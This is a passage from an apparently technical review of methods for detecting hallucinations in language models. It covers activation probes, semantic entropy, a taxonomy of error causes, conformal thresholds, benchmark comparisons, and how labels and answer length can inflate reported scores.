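A user may want a warning before the model has written anything. The DRIFT detector of Bhatnagar and colleagues, a small network with several million parameters, reads the activations of a question's tokens at one intermediate layer. The researchers trained it on answers that GPT-4o had marked right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. It can run while the model starts writing, and it takes less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token.

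On four question sets with Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87 from the question alone and 0.87 to 0.94 when it also read the answer, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. The researchers chose the best layer for each combination of model and question set, which favours methods that have layers to choose from.

On WebQuestions, one of the sets, performance peaked around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. This fits their idea that the last layers discard information about confidence, but the information may only become harder for a small detector to extract.

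### Failure on new kinds of questions

The main objection to trained detectors is that a probe is itself a learned model, so it may also have to extrapolate, and it can fail on data unlike its training set.

A probe can do well on a mixed set of questions by learning which subjects are hard for the model, without detecting whether the model knows a particular answer. Kossen and colleagues raise this possibility for probes trained on correctness, and they found a similar shortcut in their own results. Their biomedical question set contained many yes-or-no questions, which have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. A probe could score well just by recognising the type of question.

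*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes transfer. The paper's own probe, CLAP, reads the activations from every layer at the end of the answer and learns how much weight to give each layer. With Llama 7B, a version trained on trivia scored 0.82 on trivia, and a version trained on questions from Google searches scored 0.87 on those. On questions about which country a city is in, the two versions scored only 0.57 and 0.56.

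This is a severe failure on a simple kind of question. One likely reason is that the city questions all have the same form and subject, so a probe can't improve its predictions by detecting which subjects are hard. The distance detectors for news summaries had the same problem, since they could distinguish between sources but not between good and bad summaries from the same source.

However, one probe trained on trivia with Gemma 2B scored slightly higher on the city questions (0.79) than on trivia (0.76). Two other probes trained on the same data fell from about 0.77 on trivia to 0.72 and 0.66 on the city questions, so the design of the probe also matters.

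The same experiments challenge the claim that semantic entropy probes transfer best. CLAP's AUROC, averaged over 20 pairs of training and test sets, was 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes, depending on the model. It was within a few per cent of the AUROC of ordinary single-layer probes trained on correctness, so those must also have easily beaten semantic entropy probes. Kossen and colleagues had found the reverse. The difference may be partly because three of the five datasets in the later study used a fixed form of question about cities, players or films.

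Broader training data may help probes generalise. Obeso and colleagues found that on short trivia answers, probes trained only on long, varied answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many training examples they had. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained DRIFT on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, using a fixed layer. Most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. These are much better than the results on city questions, but all four sets mix many subjects, so a probe could still benefit from recognising hard subjects.

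The steering experiments show that the unknown-name feature influences what the model does, so it can't be merely an accident of the data used to find it. This makes it more plausible that activations contain a real signal, but a particular probe may not have learned to detect it.

### Recall or truth

Even a probe that transfers well may detect whether the model can recall an answer rather than whether the answer is true. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method detects cases where the model is uncertain but answers anyway. They say it cannot detect errors learned from false training data or mistakes in reasoning, but they don't test either separately. Some indirect evidence comes from Kossen and colleagues, whose probes predicted semantic entropy from activations considerably better than other probes predicted correctness. This suggests that activations reflect the model's uncertainty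 more directly than the truth of its answers.

The entity probes also work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues passed one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probe achieved on its own model's answers. The probe can't be detecting the first model's ignorance directly, because it has no access to that model's activations. It may instead be detecting names that the second model doesn't recognise, and models trained on similar text tend to lack the same facts.

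Two other results fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller one lacks the knowledge to verify. A probe on the smaller model would then raise false alarms about facts that are new to that model.

The best evidence that the internal states register more than failed recall is the entity probes' success on mathematics, where most errors don't involve an unknown name. But each solution received the score of its riskiest token, so longer solutions had more chances to score high. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length could account for part of the result. Results from other reasoning tests are inconsistent. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps, Suresh and colleagues' probe scored 0.84 with Vicuna-7B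 but 0.50, the same as guessing, with Llama-3.1-8B.

For catching fabrications, tracking recall would be enough. It would not help with the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, which the model recalls confidently.

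## Which false statements do these signals miss?

A signal of missing knowledge can miss learned falsehoods, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, as well as other kinds of errors. Whether a signal can catch a false statement depends largely on what caused the error.

### Four causes of error

| Cause | Example | Is the subject unfamiliar? | Do repeated answers disagree? | What could reveal the error |
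|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | An invented birthday for Adam Kalai | Usually | Usually | Most of the signals covered so far |
| Known fact wrongly applied | Naming the wrong one of two scientists, despite knowing the fact that rules him out | No | Sometimes | Rewording the question, some probes |
| Falsehood learned from the data | The Eiffel Tower in Dubai | No | Rarely | Outside evidence |
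| Faulty reasoning | Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Not necessarily | Often | Comparing final answers, checking the steps |

Fabrications belong in the first row. In the other three, the training text may cover the subject well.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* derives a similar list from a simple model of how a prompt leads to an answer. The prompt activates associations, which the paper calls keys, and each key favours some answer:

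P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) P(y | x, k)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and k is a key. In one example, the prompt describes a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The label fits both men, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, perhaps because it links the label more strongly to him. Suppose the label has a weight of 0.7 and the All-Stars clue 0.3, and each leads reliably to its own answer. The model will then sample the wrong name 70% of the time, although it knows everything it needs.

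The paper distinguishes four classes of error by which part of the formula goes wrong:

- **Knowledge deficit:** even the right key leaves the probability spread over several answers.
- **Wrong knowledge:** the right key leads reliably to a wrong answer.
- **Context distraction:** the right key would give the right answer, but another key outweighs it, as with Clapton.
- **Unstable inference:** several keys have similar weights, so the answer changes between attempts.

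Faulty reasoning is not a separate class. A miscalculation would count as wrong knowledge if the model repeated it every time, and as unstable inference if it varied.

The researchers sorted errors into these classes by testing separately whether the model had the relevant knowledge and by sampling its answers repeatedly. The table gives the shares for trivia and school mathematics. A few errors fell outside all four classes.

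| Class | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | 47.6% | 7.2% |
| Context distraction | 11.2% | 47.1% |
| Unstable inference | 2.4% | 20.0% |

These shares are rough, and the researchers warn against comparing them closely because the sorting rules differed between question sets. The labels are also based on the model's behavior rather than a search of its training text, so a model that always makes the same guess could count as having learned a falsehood. But if the figures are approximately right, a perfect detector of missing knowledge would catch little more than a third of the errors on trivia questions, which mostly test recall.

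### Certainty despite knowledge

A model that has learned a falsehood can be certain of a wrong answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that this doesn't explain, in which the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one and still scores as certain. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search later that year with more prompts. The two papers share several authors and most of their method, so they count as one line of evidence.

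The later study tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in three steps.

1. **Knowledge.** The researchers asked each question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A model knew the answer if all six attempts matched the reference exactly. On TriviaQA, the models knew about 66% of the answers and failed all six times on about 30%. The researchers set aside the few questions in between.
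2. **Error.** They asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Between 4% and 14% of the answers were now wrong. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under an instruction to be truthful it named the Arctic fox.
3. **Certainty.** They measured the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.

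The threshold classed between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the base version of Mistral, first-token probability classed 18% of these errors as certain on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Semantic entropy classed 11% as certain on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions.

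These are shares of only one kind of error. Even at the top of both ranges, errors made with certainty would affect only about 6% of the questions a model knew (43% of 14%).

Some of these errors are also called "certain" even though the model was not very confident in them. Any threshold that separates the two groups imperfectly will leave some errors on the wrong side. In one test in the earlier paper, the threshold for Mistral was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-trained version of Mistral, where about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

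To test whether these errors are just noise, the researchers checked whether the same questions caused them under different prompt introductions. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors from two groups of prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random selections of errors. Something about these particular questions therefore seems to cause the errors. In a few cases, the reference answer may be at fault. A manual check of 40 answers marked wrong found one that was essentially right, and such cases could be more common among high-certainty answers.

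Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by shifting the activations in 48 attention heads away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models knew, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had failed six times. The shift adds no facts, so the difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

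All of these errors are recoverable, since the model answered correctly under another prompt. But resampling under the same prompt may never produce the right answer. Varying the wording as well as the random seed would be more likely to produce it.

The researchers also tested which methods would have withheld the errors the model made with certainty. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on these, partly because of how the researchers selected them. Probes did almost as well on these errors as on others, which is more informative. A probe trained on errors from one kind of introduction also worked nearly as well on errors from the other kinds, with a difference of less than 5%. The activations therefore seem to contain some trace of these errors that the output probabilities do not.

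### Errors that survive rewording

Kim and colleagues studied errors that no rewording fixes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They reworded each question 30 times without adding hints, and combined the rewordings with several instructions and five sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that the model got wrong under the original prompt into three groups: recoverable errors (right under at least one combination), persistent errors (never right, with no uncertainty expressed) and expressed uncertainty (never right, with uncertainty expressed at least once).

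In the first version of the test, all three instructions asked only for an answer. The second version added an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model was uncertain. This reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of the wrong answers, and the share of expressed uncertainty rose by nearly as much.

They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and gave each one only the original prompt. Seven of the detectors used some form of uncertainty. The table gives the average share of each group that these seven missed.

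| Label | Share of wrong answers, answer-only instructions | Missed | Share of wrong answers, "I don't know" allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Recoverable error | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The detectors therefore missed half of the persistent errors left after the models had a chance to admit ignorance. They also gave answers that expressed uncertainty the highest average risk score, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persistent and recoverable errors each averaged 0.42. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they do not consider admissions of doubt hallucinations.

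The design allows an interpretation more favorable to the detectors. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model expressed it under any one combination, but the detectors scored the response to the original prompt, which asked for a best guess. Many of the responses in this group may therefore have been confident wrong answers. If so, the detectors gave high scores to questions on which the model would have expressed uncertainty if the prompt had invited it, as a good detector of missing knowledge should.

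Selection also affects the 50.4%. The last 4% are questions on which the model never said "I don't know" when invited to. Questions chosen because the model consistently showed no doubt are bound to be hard for detectors that look for doubt. Kim and colleagues reply that the result is not circular, since the methods had no access to the rewordings or the labels. They are right that the selection did not guarantee that the detectors would fail, but it made failure more likely. The 50.4% is also an average across detectors that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

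Lucky guesses are also a bigger problem here than with ten rewordings. Thirty rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 combinations, which raises the chance of guessing a birthday correctly at least once from about 3% to about 71%. In the typical recoverable case, 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer for Gemma and 13% for Llama, which a model could match by guessing among six to eight plausible answers. Kim and colleagues treat the rate of persistent errors as an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the knowledge, but lucky guesses could make unreachable knowledge look recoverable, so the true rate could be higher than this limit.

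The labels are at least stable. Using about ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as using all 30. For Llama, the labels agreed 85% of the time across sampling settings, even though the wording of the answers matched only 34% of the time.

Among the detectors based on uncertainty, those that read internal states did best on persistent errors, and caught more of them than of recoverable ones. Detectors that relied on doubt expressed in the output did worst on persistent errors and best on expressed uncertainty. These results fit those for probes on certain errors, but the internal group contained only four methods, two of which also belonged to another group.

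Detecting a persistent error rarely helped correct it. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

Inviting the model to say "I don't know" looks like a signal in its own right that is easy to obtain, since it exposed most of the persistent errors. But the experiment can't show how often the invitation would make the model withhold a right answer, because questions it answered correctly under the original prompt kept their label whatever happened later.

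### Two known facts and one wrong choice

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests whether models use facts they know. Its main question set, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question asks whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, and only the last fact distinguishes him from Einstein.

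In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If a model answered both correctly but still chose Einstein, it had failed to apply what it knew.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have lowered its rate. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of the errors. These figures somewhat overstate what the models knew, because random guessing gets two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so comparing the candidates was easy when the models were given the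 facts.

The models' stated confidence did not reliably show whether an answer was right. For DeepSeek without reasoning, it averaged 85% for both right and wrong answers. For GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting, it averaged 91% for right answers and 81% for wrong ones.

The researchers then ran several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors given no reference material had AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.657. MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against documents, did best, scoring 0.987 when it compared the evidence for the two candidates using their complete profiles.

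That comparison is unequal, as the researchers point out. They built the questions from those profiles, so MiniCheck was given the fact needed to judge each answer, while the other detectors worked without it. A system that had the profiles could also give them to the model before it answered, which would prevent most of the errors. The result shows that outside evidence can expose this kind of error, but it does not show that MiniCheck is a better detector when all the detectors have the same information, or how well checking would work if the system first had to find the right documents.

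*When the Wrong Key Wins* uses the same questions and Llama model as the earlier work, shares some of its authors, and reports identical scores for the existing detectors on Scientist QA. Its figures therefore don't independently confirm the earlier ones. It also adds a new detector and results on other question sets.

The detector looks for keywords that pull the model towards the wrong answer. Its basic measurement is

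uₖ = m(x) − m(x without k)

where m is the lead of the chosen answer over the alternative, in average log-probability per token, and k is a keyword in the prompt.

1. Neutralise each keyword in turn, by replacing its vectors with an average vector, and record the change in the lead.
2. Remove an influential keyword and have the model answer again.
3. Repeat the measurements on the keywords that remain.
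4. Pass all the measurements to a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

If the model wrongly chose Clapton because of "Warner Bros. Records", removing that phrase should make the All-Stars clue decisive and switch the answer to Stewart by a clear margin. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, removing the clue should leave neither answer clearly ahead. The second round of measurements is necessary because keywords strongly influenced right answers too. Neutralising a keyword moved the lead by an average of 0.50 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones.

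The table compares AUROCs. The first column covers only the Scientist QA questions for which the model knew both facts.

| Detector | Scientist QA, facts known | Scientist QA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 |
| Linear probe on middle layers | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 |
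| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on Scientist QA, so these errors mostly did not show up as disagreement among sampled answers. Keyword removal did much better, and a version trained only on scientists scored 0.931 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. But the method has to compare the chosen answer with an alternative, which someone asking for a birthday does not supply. Scientist QA provides two candidates, one of which is always right, and for GSM8K the researchers had a language model invent the alternative.

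The results also don't fully match the paper's argument about classes of error. Keyword removal should work best on context distraction errors, but it scored highest on TriviaQA, where only 11% of errors were of that kind. The trained classifier may be detecting other signs of error, such as a narrow lead of one answer over the other.

To test whether repeating a fact changes a model's later choices, researchers further trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Both people in a pair shared certain facts, but the training data repeated one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. The greater the imbalance, the more strongly that fact later shifted the model's choices towards the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was about ten times larger in Ministral-3 than in Llama 3.2. Familiarity can therefore favour the wrong answer, as with Sydney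 and Canberra.

### Faulty reasoning about familiar things

Some errors involve no obscure facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong action 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4%. Every question is about ordinary objects, and the prompt contains the information needed to choose correctly. A corpus search for car washes, short distances and walking would find plenty of support.

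Faulty reasoning can still be detectable, as the GSM8K scores of SelfCheckGPT and the linear probe show. Neither detector has to identify gaps in the training data, because when a model is uncertain about a calculation, its answers may vary between attempts.

In a 2025 study of medical hallucinations, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the hallucinations that remained after attempts to reduce them to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The cause of an error is hard to judge from a written answer, because a model may reason badly for lack of a fact it never mentions. If the physicians' judgement is about right, a signal that detected only missing knowledge could catch at most about a third of those errors.

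## How useful would a warning be in practice?

A detector that misses many errors can still be worth running. Its value depends on how common false answers are, how many true answers it also flags, and what the system does when it flags an answer.

### How many warnings are right

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 20% of the true ones. It flags 400 of the 500 false answers and 1,900 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 17% of its 2,300 warnings are right. This is still a good detector, with an AUROC of about 0.88 if the risk scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows how the same detector performs when errors are rarer or more common.

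| Share of answers that are false | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Share of warnings that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% | 9.7% |

This detector flags 80% of false answers and 20% of true ones, so a warning multiplies the odds that an answer is false by four. When 5% of answers are false, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19. When 30% are false, they rise from 3:7 to 12:7, although the detector's AUROC is the same in both cases.

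A detector can be useful even if few of its warnings are correct. When 1% of answers are false, finding one false answer takes an average of 100 checks if answers are picked at random, but about 26 if only flagged answers are checked. Those 26 checks are worthwhile only if the harm from a false answer outweighs the effort of making them. When 30% of answers are false, finding one takes fewer than two checks of flagged answers.

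A stricter threshold would make the same detector's warnings more reliable, but it would miss more errors. If it flagged only 1% of true answers, it would catch about 26% of the false ones. Among 10,000 answers with a 5% error rate, 130 of its 225 warnings would be correct, but it would miss 370 false answers.

### Thresholds with a limit on false alarms

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate, the share of true answers that the detector flags, stays below a chosen limit. The developer collects n answers known to be true, the calibration set, and computes their risk scores. A new answer with score t then gets a conformal p-value:

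p = (1 + number of calibration answers scoring t or higher) / (1 + n)

To limit false alarms to 10%, the system flags an answer if p is at most 0.1. With 1,000 calibration answers, that means at most 99 of them scored at least as high as the new answer. If the new answer is true and comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. This holds for any detector, even one that assigns scores at random, which would catch only about 10% of false answers.

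*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) extends this approach to several scores at once. If a system flagged an answer whenever any one of four scores had a p-value of 0.1 or less, its false-alarm rate could reach 40%. The paper's method instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, gives each its own limit, and flags the answer if any p-value is below its limit. With four scores and a chosen false-alarm rate of 10%, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. One extreme score or four moderately high ones can therefore trigger a warning. With a large enough calibration set, the false-alarm rate is very likely to stay below the chosen rate.

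The experiments don't test that guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that 1,000 calibration examples were too few for a strong guarantee, and they adjusted the limits by trial to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the combined method caught 82% to 91% of the questions labelled as prone to hallucination on TriviaQA and 57% to 71% on CoQA. Its main advantage was consistency. Similarity in wording between sampled answers was the best score for two of the four models on CoQA, but it caught only 30% to 57% on TriviaQA. If 5% of answers were false, a detector that caught 91% of them with a 10% false-alarm rate would still be right in only about a third of its warnings.

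Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a test that needs only one answer. For each token, they compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. They pool the token entropies from true answers into a reference distribution F, where F(h) is the share of tokens with entropy of at most h. The score of a new answer combines its average and maximum entropy:

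score = √(F(average) × F(maximum))

If an answer's average entropy is higher than that of 90% of reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of 99%, its score is 0.94.

Their theorem assumes that the token entropies in a true answer are independent draws from one distribution. The false-alarm rate then falls exponentially with the number of tokens m:

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

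where μ₀ is the average token entropy in true answers, μ is a higher average used to set the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a gap of 0.5 between μ and μ₀, an answer needs about 640 tokens before the bound falls to 10%. If the calculation uses only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, a little over 40 are enough. A birthday takes about three. The theorem also promises to catch false answers as they get longer, but only if some of their tokens have higher entropy than any token in a true answer.

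Villani and colleagues accept that independence does not strictly hold and that the test is weak on answers under 10 tokens. They also calculated AUROCs on the same answers they used to build the reference distribution. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the new score's AUROC was within about 0.02 of perplexity's on all eight question sets. The theory is interesting, but in these tests the score added little to perplexity, which is a much older measure.

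A detector calibrated to flag at most 10% of true answers will still meet that limit if the share of false answers falls from 5% to 1%, although a smaller share of its warnings will be right. But it can exceed the limit if the true answers change. Suppose a company calibrates a detector on trivia, but its users then ask about tax law, where even correct answers get higher risk scores. The detector might then flag 30% of the true answers. An update to the language model can have the same effect. A change in the questions is a particular problem for detecting extrapolation, because questions beyond the training data are also likely to differ from the calibration questions.

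In HalluScan, the comparison of detectors on small models, Cherif tested how well thresholds chosen on one subject work on another. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions and 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge science questions. Thresholds chosen on either of the first two sets had an average F1 score of only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of warnings that are right and the share of errors caught.) The same thresholds scored 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on TruthfulQA, but flagging every answer would have scored higher, at 0.85 and 0.96.

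### Which detectors lead

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. All the detectors scored the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled. The table gives the average AUROC for eight detectors.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
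|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (trained on activations) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (trained on activations) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation (the model judges its answer) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between samples) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
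| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

SAPLMA and MIND, two small networks that read activations, were the most consistent. Several other detectors that used activations did worse than perplexity, so access to activations wasn't enough by itself. SAPLMA and MIND also had the advantage of training on marked answers from the same dataset as the test questions, so their scores don't show how well they would do on a new subject.

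The ranking of detectors changed with the task. On multilingual questions with Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity scored 0.79, MIND 0.75 and self-evaluation 0.52. On computer code with the same model, self-evaluation scored 0.77, MIND 0.66 and perplexity 0.54. SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on tool calls, while no detector scored above 0.70 on summaries. Of these tests, TriviaQA comes closest to measuring how well a detector catches fabrications, and MIND scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on it.

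Some of the lower scores are probably too high. For each test set, the benchmark uses the test answers themselves to decide whether a high detector score means more or less risk, and none of the published averages is below 0.5. A detector that ranks risky answers as safer is therefore scored as if it had ranked them correctly. This matters most on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, leaves only about 33 for testing, and the scores for the Llama models fit a split of 10 answers of one kind and 23 of the other. With that split, a detector that assigned random scores would average about 0.59 under this method.

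Cherif also reversed the scores of three of the six detectors in HalluScan after seeing the results. The most elaborate of them, which retrieves evidence and checks each claim against it, still had an AUROC of only 0.454. The highest score for any subject was 0.93, for agreement between samples on ARC-Challenge, but only five of the 200 answers in that test were wrong.

### How labels and answer length inflate scores

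Many studies have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, and marked answers scoring below 0.3 as false. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches. The score is 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) replaced these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments. People also marked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with the human marks was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. With the new labels, the AUROC for a Mistral model on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for perplexity and from 0.836 to 0.729 for semantic entropy. But both AUROCs rose for a Llama model on TriviaQA.

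*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Random labelling errors pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but errors that correlate with the detector's score distort the ranking of detectors. Length can cause such a correlation, because ROUGE-L gives lower scores to long answers and some detectors, such as those that use the probability of the whole answer, give them higher risk scores.

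The distortion can be large. Suppose half of all answers are true, half are long, and length has nothing to do with truth. A detector that flags long answers is then no better than chance, with a real AUROC of 0.5. If every long true answer is wrongly labeled false, all the answers labeled true are short and two-thirds of those labeled false are long, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels depended on matching words, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Janiak and colleagues, however, report that simple measures of length often match or beat more complex detectors. Part of the link between length and error may be real, since a model that lacks a fact might write more to avoid stating it. But in the tests by Villani and colleagues, which also used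 a language model as the judge, their entropy score beat answer length 85% of the time.

Published scores for semantic entropy depend heavily on the set-up. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B models, it scored 0.92 in Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's multiple-testing study, 0.83 in *The Illusion of Progress* and 0.71 in OpenHalDet. The studies drew 20, 10 and 5 samples respectively and labelled the answers differently. The multiple-testing study judged answers with ROUGE-L and counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers passed. A question with 15 correct answers and 5 different wrong ones counted as a hallucination. This rule favours scores that measure disagreement, such as semantic entropy.

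Language models judge answers better than word matching does, but they also make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps compute the risk score, its errors may affect both and inflate the result.

### Cost, access and stronger models

OpenHalDet measured the running time of detectors on up to 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity and SAPLMA took about 5 seconds. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds, and most methods that sampled five more answers took between 434 and 453 seconds. Sampling takes even longer with a model that reasons at length, because the model repeats its reasoning for each answer.

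Detectors that read activations save computation but need marked answers for training. In the timing runs, with only about 60 training answers per dataset, SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.58 and MIND 0.63, while perplexity scored 0.77. With the full training data, SAPLMA and MIND each averaged about 0.73 on the same four datasets. The timing runs had only about 20 test answers per dataset, so their exact figures are unreliable, but a company with few marked answers may do better with perplexity.

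A system can also save computation by reserving detectors that need extra model runs for risky questions. Cherif estimates that sending 40% of questions to a lightweight classifier and the rest to methods that need five extra runs would cut the average from five extra runs to three. The estimated AUROC for this combination is 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation on every question. The 0.634 figure is a weighted average of the separate methods' scores, not a measurement of the combined system.

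Customers of closed models can't read activations and often can't see token probabilities, so they are left with detectors that use only text. In OpenHalDet, these detectors averaged between 0.61 and 0.68 across the four models. The developer can run a probe on activations with almost no extra computation, so the best warning that needs little computation would have to come from the company that runs the model.

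Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest model in OpenHalDet is Llama 3.3 70B, on which MIND averaged 0.80 over seven datasets, compared with 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. The higher score on the larger model is mildly encouraging, but Llama 3.3 70B is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable closed models that Villani and colleagues tested belong to the GPT-4.1 family, which is also several generations old.

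A warning becomes less useful as models improve, even if the detector's AUROC stays the same. The median error rate in those tests was 27%, close to the bottom row of the first table. If a stronger model gets only 1% of everyday questions wrong, most of the same detector's warnings will be false alarms.

Developers also train models to decline questions they can't answer. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. The newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so a warning could be very useful on questions like these. But the remaining errors are probably harder to detect, because the model has already declined many of the questions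 where its uncertainty was easiest to recognise. Kim and colleagues saw this pattern in the errors that persisted once models could say "I don't know".

### What to do after a flag

**Withholding every flagged answer** would lower the error rate among the remaining answers to 1.3% in the example with 5% false answers, but it would also remove 1,900 true answers to stop 400 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a true answer does good. If only 1% of answers were false, the ratio would have to be about 25.

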